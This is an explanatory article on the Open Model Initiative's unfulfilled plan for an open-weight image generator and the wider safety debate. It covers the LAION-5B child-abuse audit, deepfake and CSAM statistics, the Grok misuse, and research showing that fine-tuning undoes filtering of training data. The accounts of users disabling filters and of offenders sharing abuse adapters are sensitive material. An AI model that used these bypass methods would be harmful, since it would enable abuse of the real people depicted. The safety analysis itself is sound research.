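# The Open Model Initiative and the debate over the safety of open-weight image generators

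## What the Open Model Initiative promised and what it has produced

The Open Model Initiative (OMI) is a project to develop AI models for generating images, and eventually video and audio, that anyone may download, alter and use free of charge. Three organisations founded it in June 2024: Invoke, which sold image-generation software to professional studios; Comfy Org, the team behind ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models; and Civitai, a website where people share such models. The founders said in advance that their model should be able to produce adult content but not child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of anyone under 18, including AI-generated imagery. They also said it should be unable to imitate artists by name or depict real people without their consent.

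Much of the debate over open image generators is about whether a developer can keep a promise of that kind after giving the model away. OMI had not tested this by June 2026, two years after its launch, because it had not published a model that turns text into pictures. It had published only one component of an image generator and some datasets.

### Base models, adapters and hubs

A text-to-image model learns from a large collection of captioned pictures. In the most common design, the diffusion model, the developer adds random noise to the pictures and trains the model to remove it, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text (the prompt). Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, a file that often contains billions of numbers.

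A base model is a general model that a developer has trained from scratch. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send in prompts can refuse some prompts, check pictures before returning them, and ban people. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and users can download the file, run it on machines the developer never sees, change it and pass copies on. The developer then has no practical way of recalling it. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* describes an open model small enough to run on a consumer PC or laptop.

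Invoke offered its software as a hosted service and as a version that people run at home. In *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Portnoff (2024) collected answers from Invoke and two other companies for Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Invoke reported 73 abusive prompts on its hosted service but had no count for the home version, because it receives no data from those machines.

Open weights also let people train a model further on a smaller set of images, which is called fine-tuning. This teaches the model a style, subject or ability that it lacked or had only weakly. A full fine-tune produces a file as big as the original, so hobbyists often make an adapter instead, which is a small file of extra parameters that a user loads on top of the base model. The most common type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter or fine-tuned model that reproduces one real person's appearance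 is called a likeness model. People share all of these in large numbers on model hubs such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic analysed 230,000 models from Civitai alone in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

An adapter works only with its own base model or that model's close relatives. Anyone who builds on a base model therefore takes on its weaknesses and usually its licence, so a change in one company's terms could prompt a project like OMI.

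### The quarrel over licences

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) Medium on 12 June 2024. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024), the weights were offered under a licence for non-commercial research and a paid "creator" licence from $20 a month. The creator licence was for companies with under $1 million in annual revenue, under $1 million in investment and fewer than a million monthly users. Larger companies needed an enterprise licence. The best-known earlier Stable Diffusion models had no such fee.

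Invoke, Comfy Org, Civitai and LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles open training data, announced the initiative on Reddit on about 25 June. In the launch post, they complained that recent image and video models had come out under restrictive, non-commercial licences and with "compromised capabilities", and warned that a few large corporations might end up controlling powerful tools. They did not name a company, but they had SD3 in mind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation’s latest initiative aims to promote ‘irrevocable’ open-source AI models* (2024). The article describes SD3 as once entirely free, which is not quite right, since SD3 Medium carried the fee from the day its weights came out.

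Stability AI relaxed its licence within weeks. Its *License Update*, from July 2024, admitted that the licence had caused "confusion and concern" and that the model had "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses. A new Community License made commercial use free for anyone with revenue below $1 million a year and put no limit on the number of images. The company also promised not to ask users to delete their images or fine-tuned models unless they had broken the law, the licence or its acceptable use policy.

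That proviso gives a company considerable discretion, because the company can rewrite its acceptable use policy, as Stability AI did a year later. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) records a ban on sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025, and Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own image generator the day before. A business built on those models in 2024 would have faced narrower terms in 2025. OMI's remedy for such changes was an irrevocable licence.

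The launch post set three criteria for any model that OMI would support. "True open source" meant open and transparent development plus a permissive licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. "Capable" meant competitive with other models and flexible enough for creative work. "Ethical" meant dealing with "major, substantiated complaints" about the base model's ability to reference artists and other individuals without their consent, while treating training itself as fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. The founders thus accepted that artists might object to the use of their names in prompts, but rejected objections to training on their pictures. The wording soon softened to "recognizing fair use", with no mention of training, in the copy that Civitai (2024) posted under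 the date 26 June.

LAION is also missing from that copy. In a follow-up post a day after the launch, the Open Model Initiative said it had removed LAION from formal participation, "at their request", because of concern in the community. OMI did not specify the concern, but it may have been about the links to CSAM that researchers had found in LAION's largest dataset six months earlier. OMI also assured readers that it could curate its datasets effectively with the help it had.

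### What the base model was to leave out

The follow-up post, which survives in reposts on other forums, also contains a list of questions and answers, and this FAQ is the fullest account OMI has given of its safety design. The base model was to lack three abilities:

- recognising artists by name, without their consent, in such a way that a prompt could call up their body of work;
- generating the likeness of real people without their consent;
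- producing CSAM.

The founders expected that some users would "chafe" at this, but argued that these abilities had no place in a base model for everyone. But OMI did not intend to make the model incapable of adult content, nor did it consider such content a safety problem. Diffusion Digest's *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape, PixArt Joins Forces with NVIDIA* (2024) still reported worries about censorship, as well as doubts about the quality of the data and whether the project had enough resources.

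OMI did not say how it would achieve each exclusion, but the wording of the first rules out the link between an artist's name and the artist's style. A developer can weaken that link by removing names from the captions while keeping the pictures in the training data. This would fit both the position on fair use and OMI's plan to look for tools that let people refer to a style without naming anyone. A similar approach might partly work for well-known faces.

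CSAM calls for a different method, because removing illegal images from the training data is not enough. Portnoff explains that some models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on both adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children may be able to produce abuse material without having seen any. Developers therefore also have to keep adult content and children apart, and the simplest way is to exclude one of them from the data. OMI chose to exclude children and planned datasets that would avoid depictions of them "as a general rule". This is a form of data filtering, which means removing a kind of image from the training data so that the model does not learn to produce it.

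This choice would make the model poor at generating family photographs or illustrations for a school story. The phrase "as a general rule" allows exceptions, which OMI did not describe. Experiments are needed to show how well filtering keeps an ability out of a model, and OMI offered no evidence on the question.

The founders openly acknowledged the design's limits. They meant to optimise the base model for fine-tuning, and individuals would make their own "personal values decisions" about what to add and take responsibility for it. Even if the base model lacked an artist's style or a stranger's face, anyone could add it by training an adapter. On this view, the maker of a base model is responsible for what it can do at release, and users are responsible for the rest. That position is coherent about blame but gives little indication of how much abuse the exclusions would prevent.

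### From the Linux Foundation to one component

At the time of the FAQ, OMI had more than 100 volunteers, verbal offers of computing power and no governance structure. Comfy Org was inclined to start from an improved version of SD3's architecture. On 12 August 2024 the project joined the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and other open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2024) said that a community-led steering committee would govern OMI and that its models would have irrevocable licences "without deletion clauses or recurring costs for access". OMI planned to survey users about what they wanted, develop shared metadata standards and create a transparent dataset with captions. It would then complete an alpha model for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do what it should not. It would release an alpha version to the community, with fine-tuning scripts, by the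 end of the year.

Later in 2024 the project moved to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI, as a "Sandbox" project, the entry level. By then, public descriptions of its safety plans had already become less detailed. The Linux Foundation's announcement calls for "ethical" models without defining the word, and LF AI & Data repeated the criterion about artists and other individuals. Neither notice mentions CSAM or the plan to keep children out of the data, and nor does the launch post; those promises come from the FAQ.

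Two of the founders, Civitai and Invoke, had each made a child-safety pledge by signing up to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include cleaning training data and stress-testing models. Portnoff records that both companies considered those parts inapplicable because they developed no models of their own. That was a fair description of each company, but it meant that neither the pledges nor the reporting covered the initiative's planned model.

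The Open Model Initiative did not release an alpha model by the end of 2024, and no public release has followed. In June 2026 it listed one model and six datasets on Hugging Face. Four of the datasets, with names such as "photography" and "digital-art", last changed in August 2025. The other two date from September and October 2024. One of them is a test set of about 120,000 entries, whereas developers of base models commonly use hundreds of millions of images.

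The one model is SVQVAE, which last changed in July 2025. Bryant's *SVQVAE (Scalable Vector Quantized Variational Autoencoder)* describes a system that compresses and reconstructs high-resolution images. An encoder turns the image into a much smaller grid of vectors. The system then replaces each vector *z* with the nearest entry *e* in a learned codebook, the one that minimizes the distance ‖*z* − *e*‖. A decoder rebuilds the image from the resulting list of entries. SVQVAE can process large images tile by tile and produce reconstructions at several sizes.

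Many image generators include a component like this because generating a small compressed grid and decoding it takes much less computation than generating every pixel. But the part that connects words to pictures is a separate network, and OMI has not released one. SVQVAE takes in a picture and outputs a picture, with no text prompt, so it cannot respond to an artist's name, and the exclusions in the FAQ have no effect on it.

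The rest of the output is mostly tooling. The Open Model Initiative's *Data Pipeline* is a code repository for captioning and curating large image collections, with no published releases. OMI's licence plans also changed. In June 2024 it had largely settled on MIT or Apache 2.0, two standard software licences, but the repository uses Apache 2.0 for code and CDLA-Permissive 2.0 for weights. OMI released SVQVAE under another licence, OpenMDW. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) says that this licence covers weights, code, documentation and data together on permissive terms. The Linux Foundation has submitted the latest version of OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative, which had not approved it at last report. OMI's only model therefore seems to fall short of the exact wording of the project's first criterion, though it largely fits the intent.

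One of the founders also moved to Adobe. Kent Keirsey, Invoke's chief executive, was the first to sign the launch post and spoke for OMI when it joined the Linux Foundation. On 28 October 2025 Adobe (2025) announced that the Invoke team had joined Firefly Foundry, a service that builds private models for businesses from their own material. Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued* confirms that the founding team went to Adobe and that the hosted product closed that month, while two volunteers took over the open-source program. The dates don't support blaming the move for the missing base model, because the alpha was already ten months late and the datasets had not changed since August.

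### Phase II

Zhipeng Huang, a board member of LF AI & Data, announced OMI's second phase in an undated post that was online by April 2026. Huang chairs the initiative's new Technical Steering Committee, which sets priorities and reviews proposals on architecture, data and evaluation. Its members include people from Tencent, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), New York University and LMU Munich, and from vLLM and SGLang, two projects that make software for running large models. Huang lists no members from the three founding organisations. The strong progress that Huang credits to Phase I consists of working groups and focus areas.

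Phase II has three directions:

- **SpeedRun.** Participants look for faster ways to design and train image models, following earlier contests of the same kind for language models. OMI will curate a dataset for the purpose.
- **Recipes.** OMI will publish reproducible instructions for building models that handle several kinds of media, from preparing the data through training to serving the finished model.
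- **Evaluation.** OMI will set up shared benchmarks for tasks such as reading documents, following events in a video and acting as an agent.

Huang's post does not repeat the safety commitments of 2024. Huang lists "ethical data curation practices" among the focus areas of Phase I and mentions responsible and transparent development, but says nothing about artists' names, real people's likenesses, CSAM, children in training data or red teaming. None of the benchmarks listed in the post would measure whether a model can produce what the FAQ ruled out.

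This may be because OMI now publishes methods instead of a base model, so it has no model of its own from which to leave anything out. Still, the recipes are supposed to cover data preparation, the stage at which most of the 2024 plan would have been carried out. A tested recipe for building a dataset without images of children, with measurements of what the resulting model could and could not draw, would have been useful to other developers even if OMI never trained a full model.

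## The arguments for and against releasing image models openly

When Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that a handful of technology firms should not control AI, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2022). OMI's founders took the same position two years later. Defenders of open release also argue that nobody can take an open model away from its users, that outsiders can inspect it, and that people who abuse it are to blame for the abuse.

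### Control, permanence and blame

Keirsey (2024), in *Why an Open-Source Future Can Make AI Work for Creatives*, made the commercial case for open weights about three weeks before OMI's launch. Keirsey worried about lock-in. People who customise a hosted model with their own data cannot take the result to a competitor, so the company can keep charging them. With open weights, they own the customised model and can use it in any compatible program.

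Keirsey also opposed the demand that developers license all their training data, arguing that most commercial artists have already sold or signed away their rights, so the money would go to intermediaries and only rich companies could afford to train models. Keirsey cited Adobe, which had trained its Firefly generator on contributors' work and paid the average contributor a one-time bonus of about $25 to $50. This is a fair point about who profits from licensing, but it is less persuasive to artists who do not want to use an image generator, because owning a model would not compensate them.

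Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add a political argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may produce for every user in every country, whereas other developers can modify an open model and set different limits. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power, which OMI needed to train any model.

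For some artists, permanence matters more. In *Why Open Small AI Models Matter for Interactive Art*, Canet Sola and Guljajeva (2025) write about installations that generate pictures live in a gallery, sometimes years after the artist made the work. Such a piece stops working if it depends on a service that closes, a risk that artists avoid if they have a local copy of an open model. Canet Sola and Guljajeva point out that OpenAI retired its DALL·E 2 image generator despite demand from users. In March 2026, OpenAI also decided to shut down the app and website for its video generator, Sora, and the interface through which other software could use it, when Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

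The argument about blame bears most directly on safety. In its 2023 statement to Congress, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, Stability AI compared its models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and wrote that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage". OMI made much the same argument about fine-tuning in its FAQ. The Taipei Times columnist had already identified a problem with the comparison. Photoshop might produce a better fake, but Stable Diffusion was free and took far less skill. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in 2022 that the misuse was foreseeable and that Stability AI and OpenAI shared responsibility for it. The two positions are partly compatible. The user committed the abuse, but a developer who could have made it harder without giving up much may still have had a duty to do so.

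### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

The claim about inspection was tested in practice in December 2023, when David Thiel of Stanford University reported that some of the links in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on part of it.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers searched the dataset without having to view the pictures. They mainly looked for matches with hashes, the digital fingerprints of known abuse images that child-protection organisations keep in databases. They reported the matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. According to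 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, the researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances and had about a third of them validated externally.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once, though it complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication. It then checked the links against more than 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, as well as hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 the Stanford team had confirmed, and released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then. That bound holds only for material the organisations had already catalogued. A hash cannot match a picture that nobody has reported, so the original dataset may have contained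 more.

Human Rights Watch searched LAION's dataset for ordinary photographs of children. It found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children after reviewing fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset. Some pictures came with details that made the child easy to trace. LAION removed the ones it was told about. Human Rights Watch said it could do this research only because the dataset was open, and that AI companies' private datasets remain unexamined.

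Human Rights Watch also argued that the pictures' influence cannot be removed from models already trained on the old dataset. LAION-5B came out in March 2022 and Stable Diffusion five months later, so people had been copying and adapting the model for 16 months before Thiel's report. Cleaning the dataset could only help with later models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models". The company Runway did remove an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face that August, days after a researcher had asked why it was still there. Runway described this as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

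It is hard to know how much the illegal pictures changed what the models could do. The Stanford paper, which 404 Media quotes, says they may not have drastically increased the models' ability to combine sexual content with children, but probably had some influence. It also raises the concern that repeated copies would reinforce the images of particular victims.

The audit is good evidence for open data, but not for open weights alone. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, a complaint LAION makes about Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Keirsey agreed on a DataStax podcast that users cannot understand a model if its developer releases the weights without explaining how the dataset was built and captioned. OMI's plan for a transparent dataset would have met that standard.

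### What developers give up, and who bears the cost

A developer cannot recall an open model or monitor how people use it, so safeguards that depend on users' cooperation are weak. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the first Stable Diffusion as an example. Stability AI released it with a licence that banned misuse and a filter to block explicit pictures. Users who had downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and the company had no effective way to enforce the licence.

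They compare this with DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had launched as a closed service four months earlier. OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked some prompts, checked the output and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of DALL·E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

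A permissive licence may suit both developers and artists, but the people in such images get none of the benefits described above and never agreed to the risk. Many of them have never shared a nude picture. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it, describes a worse case in *Harm without limits* (2026). Offenders have trained adapters on the abuse images of a woman who is now in her twenties, and have shared the adapters for free.

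Critics can hold these views without supporting a ban on open weights. Kamachee and colleagues object to releasing capable models with weak safeguards, but they say that open models help to spread power and support safety research. They also say that developers could greatly reduce the abuse without giving up open release.

### What the counts measure

No published total isolates the abuse that people commit with open models. The available figures count different things, and each has gaps.

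The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, against 13 in 2024, and put 65 percent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. The charity also reports the rise in videos as 26,385 percent, a figure that is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. The counts include only material its analysts found and judged illegal, so they leave out material on private devices and most of what passes through encrypted channels. AI-generated material was still a small part of the charity's overall caseload.

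In the United States, NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The total doesn't measure the number of images, however, and Kamachee and colleagues note that it also covers matters such as grooming guides and "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs. Data on images of adults is even more limited. The research company Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023, but not how many images those visitors made.

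These totals don't show which models produced the material. The evidence linking it to open models comes from observing offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems their "tool of choice" and has seen warnings on dark-web forums against using hosted services, which might log users' activity. Some forums ban members who use such services. Analysts found 202 custom models for making abuse material on one forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. People usually need a base model's weights to make and share such custom models, so the finding is fairly direct evidence of a link to open release.

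That is strong evidence about organised offenders who care about anonymity, but much weaker evidence about schoolboys who use nudify apps and probably don't know which models the apps run on.

### The dispute over marginal risk

People made sexual fakes long before 2022, and some would make them with closed tools if no open ones existed. The question for policy is therefore about marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it:

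1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from bioweapons to phishing, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also used the steps to assess automated searches for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low.

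For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models was "considerable" and that good defences looked hard to find. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But open models could be adapted to a specific person, and people with no skill could then use the result. Image models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, so Kapoor and colleagues thought stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They did think it was feasible, and warranted, to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to making NCII.

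A few months later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration addressed the question in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president. The report concluded that open models increased the risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both closed models and older technology, because of the volume and speed of production. But it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead.

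Both sides can quote the NTIA report, but its recommendation against restrictions has little to do with image generators. An executive order had limited the report to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and no open text-to-image model of the time had even 10 billion. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which NTIA used as an example of the harm, had 860 million. The recommendation applied to much larger models, mainly ones that produce text.

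Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare open models with. The first open image generators added a great deal compared with Photoshop. How much open generators add compared with closed ones depends on how well companies police the closed services. Because people already have older open models on their computers, a new one may add little unless it is better, easier to use or more adaptable. This last comparison would have applied to a model from OMI, which wanted its model to be both competitive and easy to fine-tune.

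### Grok and the limits of closed models

NTIA had already noted that the sexual fakes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. A much larger case began in late December 2025, when people widely misused the image-editing feature of Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make NCII. Genevieve Oh, a researcher cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. Some of these images may have been consensual, and one peak hour can't be used to calculate a total, but the scale was clearly large.

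Weeks earlier, Kamachee and colleagues had found Grok's video generator less skewed towards explicit content on Reddit than the leading open video models. That comparison measured how people had been using the system and could not predict what they would do once a feature made abuse easy. xAI had also chosen to allow explicit video, unlike most of its closed competitors.

Keeping the weights private does not make a model safe, but it does let the operator change the model. After a public backlash, Musk's social network X limited some of the sexual deepfakes, although Grok would still make the images, according to the NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite. The company could have withdrawn the feature for every user at once, as OpenAI did with Sora. No developer can withdraw an open model this way, and artists value open models for that reason.

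### Whether safeguards matter once unsafe models exist

Kamachee and colleagues use the term "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the argument that once capable models with weak safeguards are in circulation, a careful developer gains nothing by adding safeguards to the next one, because abusers will use the others. Mostaque had made a similar argument in 2022, when he told critics that fake images would inevitably increase and that people would have to adapt.

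They reply that most harm does not come from the most determined people. Many perpetrators of NCII are minors, and extra effort may deter someone acting on impulse. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that more than 80 percent of those arrested in South Korea's 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes were teenagers. Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases shape later ones, because users build tools and habits around them. Models trained on the uncleaned LAION-5B are still in common use.

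Those who argue that effort matters cite online piracy as evidence. Anyone determined to find a pirated film can do so, but one review of the research estimated that legal sales rose 11 to 14 percent when search engines removed links to pirated copies. Other work found that demoting pirate sites moved users towards legal ones.

The analogy supports the general point that casual users respond to inconvenience, but it is a weaker guide to how much abuse a safeguard would prevent. The research measured legal sales, and a frustrated pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful version to switch to. Some of these people would give up and others would keep looking, but nobody has measured the proportions. The piracy measures also acted on search results, so they resemble action against hubs and nudify websites more than they resemble a developer's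 decision about training data.

A teenager can use a nudify app without ever handling the underlying model. The app's operator handles it, and has a commercial reason to get around any safeguards because doing so once serves thousands of customers. Safeguards in a base model would therefore reduce casual abuse only if they raised the operator's costs or made the results worse. A comparison of Stable Diffusion versions, one of which had explicit pictures filtered out of its training data, is more directly relevant here than piracy is.

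A weakness of the cat-out-of-the-bag argument is that it treats the capabilities of open models as fixed. Open image generators were widely available in 2024, yet the IWF found only 13 AI-generated abuse videos that year. It found thousands in 2025, as video models improved and, according to Kamachee and colleagues, a few open ones came to dominate the making of explicit video. The IWF's figures do not show which models were used to make the abuse videos. But people could do things in 2025 that they could not do a year earlier, so safeguards on new releases could still prevent some harm.

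## Whether abilities can be kept out of a model once its weights are public

Removing CSAM from the training data may not stop a model from combining adult content with what it has learned about children. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless material. They trained diffusion models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none that showed both, and the models could still draw blond people in glasses.

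This worked only above a certain amount of training data. Filtering could therefore help if it left too few pictures of one ingredient for the model to learn from. Kale and colleagues list how much a developer must remove as an open problem.

### Children or adult content

The most drastic filter removes people altogether. The developers of one early model did this and could not get the model to draw anyone, but few users would want a model that can't draw people.

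The nonprofit Thorn wrote *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit, and companies including Civitai and Stability AI. In it, they ask developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data. Thorn predicted that this would have a "significant" effect, even against people who fine-tune a model before misusing it. But the two studies it listed as background were about how models combine concepts in artificial tasks, and neither tested this kind of filtering.

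OMI's plan to leave out children was in line with this advice. Two of its founders signed the Safety by Design principles, Civitai in April 2024 and Invoke in July, the month after OMI published its FAQ, according to Portnoff. Thorn does not list Comfy Org or OMI itself as signatories.

### How to measure the difficulty

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) carried out the first direct test of filtering images of children out of training data. Their paper, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, is due to appear at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They could not legally or ethically test with CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, with the glasses representing sexual content.

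Creţu and colleagues measured how many attempts someone needs to get the unwanted picture. Let *r* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1−*r*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−*r*)^*n*. They report the smallest *n* that brings this to 95 percent.

Suppose a model produces some unwanted thing in half of all attempts. Five attempts give a better than 95% chance of producing it at least once, because 1−0.5^5 is about 0.97. If a filter cuts the success rate tenfold, to 0.05, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance rises to 59, because 1−0.95^59 is just over 0.95. A graphics processor makes a picture in seconds, so the filter delays a patient person by only a few minutes. A filter has to push the success rate very close to zero before the number of attempts becomes a serious obstacle.

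Counting attempts makes most sense for a closed model, whose users usually cannot change the weights. With an open model, people can fine-tune first and raise *r* for every later attempt. Creţu and colleagues therefore look at the total time, *t*₁ + *t*₂*n*, where *t*₁ is the time needed to adapt the model and *t*₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture. To protect an open model, a safeguard has to make *t*₁ very large. Their standard is that restoring the ability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, so that the published weights give little help.

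Current models fall far short of that standard. Training Stable Diffusion 1.x took tens of thousands of hours of graphics-processor time, whereas the usual ways of adapting such a model take less than an hour on cheaply rented hardware. Even this comparison overstates the protection, because it assumes that everyone has to adapt the model themselves. Once one person shares the result on a model hub, *t*₁ is close to zero for everybody else.

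### What happened when researchers filtered out children

Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one used both the picture and the caption, and it caught 93.9 percent of the children in a sample of 10,000 pictures of people. It also wrongly flagged 35.0 percent of the pictures that showed no child. About 7 percent of the full dataset of 2.3 million pictures showed children. The filter removed 27 percent of the dataset but still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the same detection rate would leave millions of pictures of children.

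They chose to filter out children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", but children may not be easier to detect. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, report that Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, found its age-estimation tools less reliable than its detectors for sexual content, which were about 95 percent accurate.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on this dataset and on a larger one of 34 million pictures, with and without the filter. They used the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x, and human raters judged whether the results showed a child wearing glasses. With simple prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger to reach the 95 percent mark. With automatically improved prompts, they needed 9 and 7. Filtering made the task harder, but needing 12 attempts still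 means a success rate of more than one in five. The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower numbers on the larger dataset as a sign that filtering would work even less well at commercial scale. That is plausible, since more pictures of children survive filtering in a bigger dataset. But their filter also caught a smaller share of the children in the larger dataset, 87.3 percent, so size may not fully explain the lower numbers.

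Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering had provided. After it, the filtered model from the smaller dataset needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one from the larger dataset needed no extra attempts. The children still looked about three years older. Adapting a model to depict a particular person worked about as well with the filter as without it, though only five raters, from the research team's own circle, judged those pictures.

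To find out whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have contained it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses, which means the model had learned the character and could combine it with something it already knew. Better detectors therefore would not solve the problem for open models.

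Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data offer "no protection to open-weight models". This is a fair description of the risk from people willing to fine-tune a model or download one that someone else has fine-tuned. But someone who only prompts the original model faces the same modest obstacle as the user of a closed one.

The researchers acknowledge that the stand-in has limits. Pictures of children in glasses show faces and mostly clothed people, whereas CSAM may involve bodies and poses that a model finds harder to produce. Nobody can legally check how closely the two tasks match, so the exact numbers of attempts should not be assumed to hold for CSAM. The result about fine-tuning is more general, because people use the same method to teach models all kinds of subjects.

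Filtering also damaged some ordinary abilities. Models trained on the larger dataset became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures included children. When asked for a mother, filtered models drew older women. Those trained on the larger dataset also drew women and mothers in the style of a painting more often. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. Standard measures of overall picture quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who relied on them could miss the damage.

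The experiment closely resembles OMI's plan, which was to keep adult content, leave out children and publish the weights. OMI also wanted a base model that was easy to fine-tune, which would have made *t*₁ small. Many people would have had innocent reasons to teach the model about children again, such as illustrating a school story, and a hub could hardly ban every adapter of that kind. OMI's filter might have reduced accidental or impulsive misuse of the base model, but it could not have kept the ability out of the versions people made from it.

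### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its missing users

In November 2022, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque's explanation: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". Some users accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without such restrictions. Mostaque replied that people could add adult content back by fine-tuning, and compared the model to a pizza base that they could top themselves. OMI's founders took much the same view of fine-tuning two years later.

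Kamachee and colleagues treat version 2.0 as a success for data filtering. They searched Civitai for adult models based on each version and found 37,075 for version 1.x but only 186 for version 2.x, a 199-fold difference. They also give each version's ratio of adult models to other models, which readers can use to estimate the number of other models.

| | Adult models | Ratio of adult to other models | Other models, by division |
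|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Version 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| 1.x divided by 2.x | 199 | about 2.5 | about 81 |

The 199-fold gap in adult models is mostly due to the low use of version 2.x overall. Version 1.x had about 81 times as many ordinary models, so adjusting for overall use shrinks the gap to about 2.45-fold. Adult models made up about a third of all models for version 1.x and a sixth of those for version 2.x.

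The filter may have had a larger effect than this, because it could be one reason people avoided version 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who gave that reason. But there were other reasons. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can use. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned about many celebrities and artists that the new one had not, so prompts with their names stopped working as users expected. Mostaque said the company had not deliberately removed artists' work. The counts cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the new encoder.

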